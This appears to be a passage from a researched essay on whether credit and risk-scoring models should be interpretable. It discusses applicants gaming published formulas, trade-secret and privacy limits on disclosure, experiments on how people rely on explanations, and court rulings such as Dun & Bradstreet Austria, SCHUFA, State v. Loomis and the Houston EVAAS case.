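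If the lender calls the stand-in an explanation, the 50 women have found an inaccuracy that everyone expected. But if the lender says the stand-in is the model itself, each of them can disprove that by running her own details through the published formula. The 50 are a quarter of the 200 refused women, so if eleven of the 200, chosen at random, check their own results, the chance that at least one finds a contradiction is about 96%.

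The women also need to know what data the lender has on file, or the lender could blame a difference in the data. A lender could also run the published model while an examiner is watching and change it afterwards. According to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), to guard against this the examiner must consider every model the owner might switch to while keeping performance acceptable. A cryptographic commitment like the one in ExpProof would make the switch detectable.

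### Applicants who know the formula

People can respond to a published formula by changing the behavior it measures, without changing what the lender wants to know. Economists and computer scientists study this as strategic classification. In a simple version, a rule pays a person β for each extra unit of some behavior, such as a text message sent. Her natural level is x₀, and moving to a level x costs her ½c(x − x₀)². She does best by choosing

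x = x₀ + β/c

so she changes her behavior more when the reward is larger or the change is cheaper.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this with 1,557 smartphone users in Nairobi. An app recorded how people used their phones, imitating Kenyan apps that lend money based on such data. In some weeks it offered users up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a high income or some other characteristic. Each guess came from a weighted sum of at most three features. Some users saw the formula and could try out values in a calculator, while others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

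The formula for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Björkegren and colleagues estimated c for texts at 0.035, so their model predicts that a typical user who knows the formula will send about 11 fewer texts a week. Users who saw the formula sent 17.5 fewer a week on average, though with a wide margin of error. Users who did not see it sent more, if anything. Across all the formulas, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when users saw the formula, compared with 39% when they did not.

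If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could correct for it by adjusting the constant in the formula. But people at the 90th percentile of ability to game the formula found it about twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th. The number of texts someone sent therefore came to depend on their skill at gaming as well as their income.

Björkegren and colleagues also built formulas to account for manipulation by giving less weight to behavior that is easy to change. For income, the deduction per text fell from 0.395 to 0.107 cents. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the formulas.

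| Formula | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised the error by 23%. Replacing it with a disclosed formula designed to account for gaming raised the error by 9.3%, less than half as much.

Neither percentage is a forecast for ordinary credit scoring. People can easily send more or fewer texts, but applicants can't change their age or erase a missed payment. The phone data also predicted income poorly to begin with. The experiment compared readable formulas with and without disclosure, so it measured the loss from disclosing a rule, not the loss from simplifying it. A lender that keeps its black box but sends applicants accurate counterfactuals also tells them what to change.

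Secrecy does not reliably prevent gaming either. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent months testing an African phone lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rules and took $30,000 in a day. An early draft of their paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), describes a larger case from Colombia. After local officials learned the formula that determined who qualified for social programs, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

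Lenders can also overreact to gaming. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticizes the standard theory for assuming that everyone responds perfectly, and warns that rules based on this assumption can do serious harm. If a lender expects every applicant to gain two points by gaming and raises its threshold from 10 to 12, it rejects an honest applicant who scores 11.

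Some theoretical results favor simple formulas. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves, in its model of gaming, that for any nonlinear rule, some weighted sum has at least as good a worst-case guarantee for the decision maker, although finding the best weighted sum is generally hard. A lender that expects gaming may therefore gain less from a complex model than tests on past data suggest.

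### When adjustment is improvement

Rudin replies that people can game a system mainly because someone designed it badly. Whatever raises a person's credit score should also make her a better credit risk, so the lender should want her to know the formula. Under the invented lender's formula, an applicant who saves for a year gains points and is also better able to repay. But one who borrows money from a cousin for the day of her application gains the same points. The lender could deal with this by using her average balance over the year.

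The reply works when a feature affects repayment and the lender can verify it, but not when the feature is merely correlated with repayment, like the phone habits in Kenya, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), another draft of the Kenya paper, notes that a lender could use only features that cause the outcome, but that its predictions might become less accurate. This loss would add to any accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, though the lender would face the same choice with a black box whose rules had leaked.

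*Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* examines when a rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it. In its model, if any reasonable rule can do this, a simple weighted sum can too. If none can, publishing a formula will encourage some gaming, whatever weights the lender chooses.

### Trade secrets and training data

Publishing a model also lets competitors copy it. This matters more to a company that sells predictions than to a lender, which earns its money from loans. Rudin accepts that some products might never exist without secrecy, and gives the example of BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated dangerously bad air as good during the 2018 California wildfires. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public, but concedes that too broad a ban on black boxes could discourage companies from doing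 useful work. Courts have had to decide how far trade-secret law protects such models.

Post-hoc explanations can also reveal the model. In the loan example, an applicant who knew that the score was a weighted sum could rebuild the formula from her SHAP shares. More informative explanations reveal more to competitors as well as to applicants.

A published model can also expose the people in its training data. Developers often publish a decision tree with the number of past cases in each leaf. If a leaf contains a single borrower, who was over 70, self-employed and defaulted, neighbors who know he borrowed from this lender may recognize him. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) measures how much such trees and rule lists reveal. Models from programs that search for the best solution were often smaller than those from programs that use heuristics, and revealed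 less at the same accuracy.

Models that people can't read also carry this risk. According to *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025), the structure of an ordinary random forest can expose nearly all of its training data. Developers can add random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's record, a technique called differential privacy, but the forests tested with this protection still leaked substantial parts of their data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that noise stopped the leaks completely only when the forests had become almost useless for prediction. A scorecard with five items and no case counts gives an attacker much less information.

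An examiner may want to see the alternative models that a provider rejected, but disclosing them can compromise privacy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) found that releasing many good models leaks more about the training data than releasing one, because each model reflects the data differently. It suggests that organizations keep the full set internally and disclose a few representative models. If the provider chooses which models to disclose, it could leave out those that treat applicants better, so the examiner would need to choose them herself or see the full set in confidence.

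## Experiments and interviews on who uses explanations

A published formula or a correct explanation protects people only if somebody can use it. Researchers test this by measuring three outcomes, which are understanding, trust and better decisions. People understand a model if they can work out what it does, for instance by predicting its output for a new case. Trust is their confidence in the model or in a decision based on it. People make better decisions when they follow the model where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong.

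*From Text to Trust* (2025), which tests analyses written by a language model, uses two fractions to judge how people rely on a model:

overreliance = wrong recommendations the person follows / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = correct recommendations the person rejects / all correct recommendations

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from a model, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, she follows 68 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so she decides 76 cases correctly. Explanations make her trust the model more, and she follows 76 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. She now decides 78 cases correctly, but she catches only two of the model's 20 mistakes instead of eight. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses is therefore less likely to get the loan, although a study that measured only trust and accuracy would show an improvement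 in both.

Researchers have no standard measure of appropriate reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 measures that researchers have calculated from people's decisions rather than their opinions.

### Developers

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them wanted help finding out why a model performed badly. The others described how their organizations already used explanations. Shapley values were the most common type of feature-importance explanation, and the explanations went most often to the engineers who had built the model.

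The paper lists eight examples of explanations in use. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people affected by the decisions. The interviewees gave several reasons for this, including slow calculations, the risk of exposing private data, and explanations that conflicted with experts' judgment. One insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but its method kept returning outliers.

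Another company explained credit models for banks. It used Shapley values, which could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", though customers did not yet see these statements. Such statements can easily mislead. In the original loan example, the missed payment accounts for three of the six points by which the applicant falls short of the average. The lender could tell her that the missed payment decided 50% of her refusal, although she would still be refused without it.

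Bhatt and colleagues conducted their interviews in or before 2019, mostly with members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members have a particular interest in responsible AI. Their results are therefore better evidence of why organizations kept explanations internal than of how many do so today.

Engineers often misread explanations too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census records. Six worked with an additive model and its curves, and five with SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling gaps in data. This made predicted income jump at age 38.

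Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong with age. One who saw the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Few in either group expressed suspicion, and about two-thirds of all respondents considered the model ready for use.

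The survey also supports interpretable models on one point. Respondents who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP, and the rearranged charts made them more skeptical of the model. The two models were about equally accurate, but the tools draw different charts, so chart design may explain part of the difference. Better understanding did not lead to better decisions, since both groups were equally willing to deploy the model.

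*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to analyze records of the Titanic's passengers. The novices let the SHAP charts guide their exploration, while the experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively. On ten questions about the model and data, the novices averaged 81% and the experts 74%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

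The team had to recruit twice. In the first round, 400 people scored highly on a test of AI knowledge, but interviews showed that most did not know the subject and were using generative AI during the study. Online experiments without interviews may have the same problem without the researchers noticing.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Someone who acts on a model's output needs to notice when that output is wrong. The largest experiments on this tested members of the public rather than professionals. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people were asked to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help.

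All participants saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. The conditions differed only in whether participants saw the model's formula or just its output, and in whether the model used two features or eight. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

Seeing the short formula clearly improved understanding. In the first experiment, people who saw it were better than the others at guessing what the model would predict, and the published test results imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.)

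The effect on trust depended on how the researchers measured it. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who had the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely. The third experiment measured this more directly:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

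Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the short formula and the black box either.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would catch a large mistake by showing them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The table, again calculated from the published test results, shows how much closer people stayed to this mistaken price when they could see the formula.

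| Experiment | People compared | Conditions | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | 0.01 |
| 4 | 397 | No warning | 0.37 |
| 4 | 403 | A warning that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 |

A difference of 0.35 means the average person who saw the formula stayed closer to the mistaken price than about 64% of those who did not. The researchers suggest the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. People who could predict the model's output may also have fixed on the inflated price before making their own estimate.

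The problem did not occur when people saw an on-screen warning that the apartment was unusual, or when they had made their own estimates first. A lender could adopt both measures cheaply by flagging unusual applications and having loan officers record their own view before they see the score.

Reading the formula helped the researchers find faults in the model, although it hindered participants who were estimating one price after another for a fixed fee. The researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black box. The results therefore do not show that readable models make mistakes harder to find in general. An examiner is in a similar position to the researchers. An applicant may also be more attentive than the participants were, because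 she has only one case to check and a strong reason to check it.

### Fraud analysts, loan decisions and clinicians

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on credit, fraud and other risks. Each case came with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP. The versions differed mainly in the data they used for comparison, a choice that can change which feature looks most important.

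None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios for accuracy, where 1 means no effect, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. If participants decided 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, they would decide between 75% and 83% correctly with one. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because the margin of error for a typical version would include an accuracy of 85%.

Confidence rose more clearly, with three versions raising the odds of greater confidence by 49% to 58%. If participants felt strongly confident about half of their decisions without an explanation, a 58% increase in the odds would raise that share to 61%. The version that participants found clearest was not one of these three.

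Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, so they had little reason to look for a negative result. Their findings matter for disputes because a company that wanted its reviewers to approve the model's decisions without much thought could choose a version of SHAP that raises their confidence and defend it as technically sound.

The company could not rely on the usual technical tests to reveal this effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that standard measures of an explanation's quality, such as how well it matches the model, did not predict higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which many researchers assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

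Experiments on similar tasks have had similar results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications and rated the explanations fairly easy to understand (3.7 out of 5). They relied more on the model when its reported confidence was high. Feature-based explanations did better in one comparison, but the study did not establish an overall effect on accuracy. *From Text to Trust* found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted income or reoffending.

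The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. When they used a biased model that came with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points. This figure combines the effects of the model and its explanations, so it does not prove that the explanations added to the harm. But the explanations did not help the clinicians recognize the bias, which is the kind of flaw that advocates hope explanations will expose.

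A plain confidence score can also strongly affect how people use a system. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. When the system displayed high confidence scores, participants trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses.

Some explanations do help clinicians. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of the individual image than with comparisons to typical examples. In another study it cites, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. The paper also reports that clinicians may say they are skeptical of a model's advice and still follow it, so their answers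 to a questionnaire about trust may not match what they do.

Inexperienced people may also lose the most when the advice is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made laypeople more likely to defer to the model, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. Both findings make sense if people who know little about a subject rely on whatever the model tells them. The paper concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

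### People affected by a decision

According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), an explanation of a credit score could help the person scored decide whether to take legal action, for instance if she suspects discrimination, and show her how to improve her score. It could also make people more willing to accept automated scoring. These aims can conflict, because a person who accepts a wrong decision will not challenge it.

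ResponseSource's November press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a 2026 experiment that measured acceptance of such decisions. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

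| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The release presents the results as good news for courts because explanations can strengthen trust in the process. That may be right if the rulings are correct. People who lose a fairly decided case save time and money by not appealing, and they may reasonably want to know how the court reached its decision. But none of the reported outcomes measures whether participants could tell a mistaken ruling from a correct one.

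The meaning of a fall in appeals depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavorable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal when they get no explanation. The table compares an explanation that reassures everyone equally with one that helps people recognize wrong rulings.

| Explanation | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | All appeals |
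|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Reassures everyone equally | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Helps people recognize mistakes | 70 | 330 | 400 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth. The reassuring one leads 10 more people to accept a wrong ruling, while the other leads 20 more to challenge one. A study that measures only the average intention to appeal can't show this difference.

The Dublin results give some reason to suspect that explanations discourage appeals by reassuring people. A general description of how an AI system works tells a person almost nothing about whether the system was right in her case. Yet such a description lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. In the same study, feeling respected accounted for between 61% and 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A court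 can show respect in a letter without including any information that would help someone check the ruling.

Earlier research on courts, which did not involve AI, had a similar result. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The effect on trust was weaker and not statistically significant among people who mostly blamed outside causes for the outcome of their case.

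When interests conflict, the party that writes the explanation benefits from fewer complaints even if its decision was wrong. A lender could try several accurate explanations on its customers and keep the one that produces the fewest complaints. Regulators who judged explanations by how much customers trusted them would rate this lender highly. People would find this hard to resist, since even specialists often pick whichever of several conflicting explanations matches their intuition.

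The Dublin participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who has lost a home or custody of a child may read an explanation much more carefully, or may appeal regardless of its content.

To find out whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could give participants realistic refusals and plant errors in some of them, such as a debt that belongs to someone else or a rule that penalizes one sex. They would count how many people in each group object to the flawed decisions, and how many object to the sound ones. The second count matters because an explanation that simply made everyone suspicious would also raise the first. Explanation cards, which list the conditions under which advice holds, would be good to test this way.

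There is some reason to expect disappointing results. In their review of earlier research, Naqvi and colleagues report that explanations can fail to empower non-experts even when their designers intended them to. Most of the data scientists in the census experiment missed errors that the researchers had planted, despite having training, time and the data. An applicant has one advantage over them because she knows the facts of her own life and can recognize a debt that isn't hers. But she needs to see her file to do that, and an explanation of the model may not show it to her.

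### Judges, jurors and lawyers

None of these experiments tested judges, jurors or lawyers. The reoffending task in *From Text to Trust* comes closest to a judge's use of a risk score, and the written analyses made no significant difference in that task. Results from people who read a case on a screen may not apply to judges, who also hear from the defendant and both sides' lawyers and have to give reasons that a higher court can review.

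Most public evaluations have not examined who uses explanations. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026), which reviews the evidence on AI in British administrative, civil and family justice, found that evaluations measure efficiency and not whether the technology helps people deal with their legal problems, according to Jones (2026) in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*. Legal scholars have paid more attention to fairness. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia describe procedural fairness as perhaps the most critical objection to AI judges. But the Dublin study shows that people can come to see a process as fairer without learning whether its result was correct.

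Unlike most of the experiments, a courtroom has an opponent with a reason to point out mistakes. In the apartment experiments, a short warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A defense lawyer could give a judge a similar warning by explaining what is unusual about her client and why the score doesn't allow for it. Researchers could test this with mock hearings in which some of the models contain a planted flaw and only some of the defendants have a lawyer who can question the explanation. The lawyer would first have to find the flaw, and how easily she could do that would depend on what the other side was required to disclose.

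## What courts have required and received

Courts can make a provider disclose information it would rather keep private, and they have had to decide how much to require in two kinds of case. In the first, a person challenges a decision that relied on a model. In the second, one side at a trial, often the prosecution, offers a model's output as evidence.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the national data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked.

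Her claim relied on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing them credit. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person agrees, but it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. National laws can also permit such decisions, with their own safeguards. Article 15 gives people access to their data and, when Article 22 applies, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

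The company had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its duty, although it had supplied no new information. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

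The Vienna court had also found clear signs that the company's information was false. CK and the court had received a one-line description of the calculation and a score that showed her to be a very good credit risk, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

To find out what CK needed, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
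- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value

To let her check all this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In effect, the expert wanted the company to publish its secret formula as a scorecard and supply a year of test cases.

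### Why the scoring company had to answer

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK the contract. A scoring company could once have argued that Article 22 therefore did not apply to it. The CJEU rejected that argument in *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023, and had put CK's case on hold until that judgment.

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, she would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank had never seen the calculation.

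The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the customer has a right to an explanation of the logic behind it. If bank staff weigh the score against other evidence and often overrule it, the bank can say that a person made the decision, and the customer may lose that right.

### What counts as meaningful information

The English version of the GDPR requires "meaningful" information, but the word varies across the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words mean "important". The English and German words can mean either "understandable" or "having some value". The CJEU decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information has to be both relevant and intelligible.

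The court then reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them. It concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, even if the calculation is complex. The explanation must be concise and accessible, and it must let her tell which of her data the company used.

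Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because the court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list would also fail if the company sent it without further comment. The judgment does not prevent a court from ordering the company to disclose the formula as well.

This part of the ruling is about complex formulas, so it need not count against interpretable models, whose main advantage is that a provider can publish them. The invented lender could concisely state the principle it actually applied, because its whole rule fits in a sentence: two points for every 10,000 of income, one for every 10,000 of savings, minus three for each missed payment, and ten points to pass.

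A lender that uses a black-box model has a harder task, because it may not know what principles the model applied. It could send SHAP shares or LIME weights, but these describe one output, and very different models can produce the same ones, as the earlier examples showed. The CJEU did not discuss such methods, so national courts will have to decide whether an approximate description of the model counts as an account of what it did.

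The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. Under the CJEU's ruling, she can demand the profile that the company actually sent to the operator, and the company must explain why it differs from the favorable one she received. The CJEU did not endorse the list of other people's scores, which would have let her test the formula herself. CK is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but she depends on an authority or a judge to find out whether she has received one.

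### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that this conflicts with the GDPR because a country can't decide in advance a question that courts must weigh case by case. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets to see. It may withhold some of the information, but under the GDPR's preamble it should not withhold all of it.

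This means the provider no longer decides for itself what it may keep secret. Someone with no stake in the outcome sees the formula and can compare it with what the company told the customer. In CK's case, that comparison might have exposed the false score years earlier.

Showing the material only to the judge still has a weakness. The judge can confirm that a formula gives points for living at a certain address, but would need CK to say when she moved. Judges may also need an expert to read the formula, as the Vienna court did. For lawsuits about stolen secrets, the EU's trade secrets directive allows a compromise in which the court limits documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The judge also has to be sure that the formula in the sealed file is the one used to score CK. A cryptographic commitment like ExpProof's could show this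 if the company had made it before the dispute began.

### Would a counterfactual be enough?

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficient if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it appeals to companies because it reveals little about the model. But the CJEU offered this as one possibility among others and left the finding to the national court.

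A company might read it as permission to send a single counterfactual. If the invented lender told its refused applicant only that an income of 6 would have led to approval, she would not learn that it had also used her savings and her missed payment. This explanation would fail the CJEU's own requirement that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used.

On a more generous reading, the company has to go through every item it used. The list for the refused applicant, who scored 6 and needed 10, would look like this.

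| Item | Value on file | Change that would have been enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 6 or more |
| Savings | 1 | 5 or more |
| Missed payments | 1 | None |

This is much better for her than one counterfactual chosen by the lender. It includes all three features, and she can see from it that disputing the missed payment alone would achieve nothing. If the list included her sex, and changing only that would have changed the decision, she would have strong evidence of discrimination. This is plausible, because the expert's list in CK's case mentioned date of birth, address and sex.

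The list can still mislead someone who wants to contest the decision. Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error and the lender also recorded her savings as 1 instead of 2. With both errors corrected, her score is 8 + 2 − 0 = 10, and she should get the loan. But according to the list, removing the missed payment is never enough and savings have to reach 5, so she would probably conclude she had no case. A lender that reran the corrected file would find the mistake at once.

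Even a complete list takes the lender's rule as given. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a correct counterfactual can't establish that a refusal was wrong, so applicants need other evidence, some of which they can get through the GDPR. The CJEU pointed out that people can check the facts on file through their general right of access to their data, which does not depend on the right to an explanation. An applicant with evidence the model did not consider, such as a new job contract, has a right under Article 22 to put her case to a human. But the judgment does not require a company to reveal that equally accurate models would have approved her.

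### Reasons that justify a decision

An explanation can meet the CJEU's standard without addressing what the customer most wants to dispute. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a credit model whose explanation shows that being 55 contributed 40% to a rejection. A counterfactual might also show that the bank would have approved the same person at 50. Even if both were accurate, the customer would not know whether the bank was entitled to count her age against her.

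Górski uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge may first arrive at an outcome by instinct, but the written judgment has to rest on law and evidence. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals belong to the context of discovery, because they trace how the model got its result. According to Górski, banks that send customers only such explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which they comply on paper but the customer gets nothing she can use. He would read the right to an explanation broadly, requiring banks to give a legal justification as well as a technical account.

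A justification gives a customer a claim she can contest. If a bank has to write that her existing debts leave too little income for the repayments, she can produce her bank statements to show otherwise. She can't rebut a SHAP share for "debt ratio" that way, because it only measures how much that factor contributed to the model's output.

But a justification is easier to fake than an explanation. A bank could send the same paragraph about affordability to everyone it refuses, whatever its model had calculated, and a lender whose model relied on the applicant's neighborhood would have a strong reason to do so. Górski's proposal therefore needs the CJEU's condition that the company describe the principles it actually applied. An interpretable model makes it easier to connect a justification to the model's actual calculation, because a judge can ask the bank to defend each item on a scorecard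 and the points assigned to it. With a black box, the judge can ask only about the factors that a post-hoc explanation lists.

Górski makes a legal argument and supports it with experience of building explanation systems. Experiments would be needed to test whether customers who receive justifications get more wrong decisions overturned.

### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

American law has no general counterpart to Article 15. People who challenge a government's use of a model have mostly relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

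Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not check the scores' accuracy, because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

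In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's challenge to the use of COMPAS risk scores at his sentencing. It reasoned that the scores came from his own answers and his public criminal record, and that he could check both. It also found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings in any sentencing report that contains them. These include warnings that the company behind COMPAS has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

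The court had the scores and the inputs, but no formula, post-hoc explanation or local validation study. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had turned down the company's offer to file a brief.

Because Loomis can check the inputs, he can have an arrest removed from the file if it belongs to another man. But without the formula, he can't tell whether the correction would change his score, or object that his age counts for too much. The RiskSLIM scorecard described earlier would let a defendant do both in a minute.

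The Wisconsin warnings are also of limited use because they are the same for every defendant. They give a judge a reason to distrust all scores a little, but no way to pick out a bad one. In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, a warning helped people because it described what was unusual about that apartment.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal court in Texas took a stricter view a year later. Houston's school district used a statistical model called EVAAS, from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated the software as a trade secret, and the district did not verify the scores itself.

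In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. They had received their scores and a general description of the method, but not enough information to repeat the calculation. The model also compared teachers with one another, so correcting one score could change everybody else's, and the district was reluctant to reopen the results for one mistake.

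The judge did not order SAS to publish anything. He reasoned that if a public agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, it should stop using it for such decisions, and the company can keep its secret. The district settled later that year, before a verdict, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive but need not follow it.

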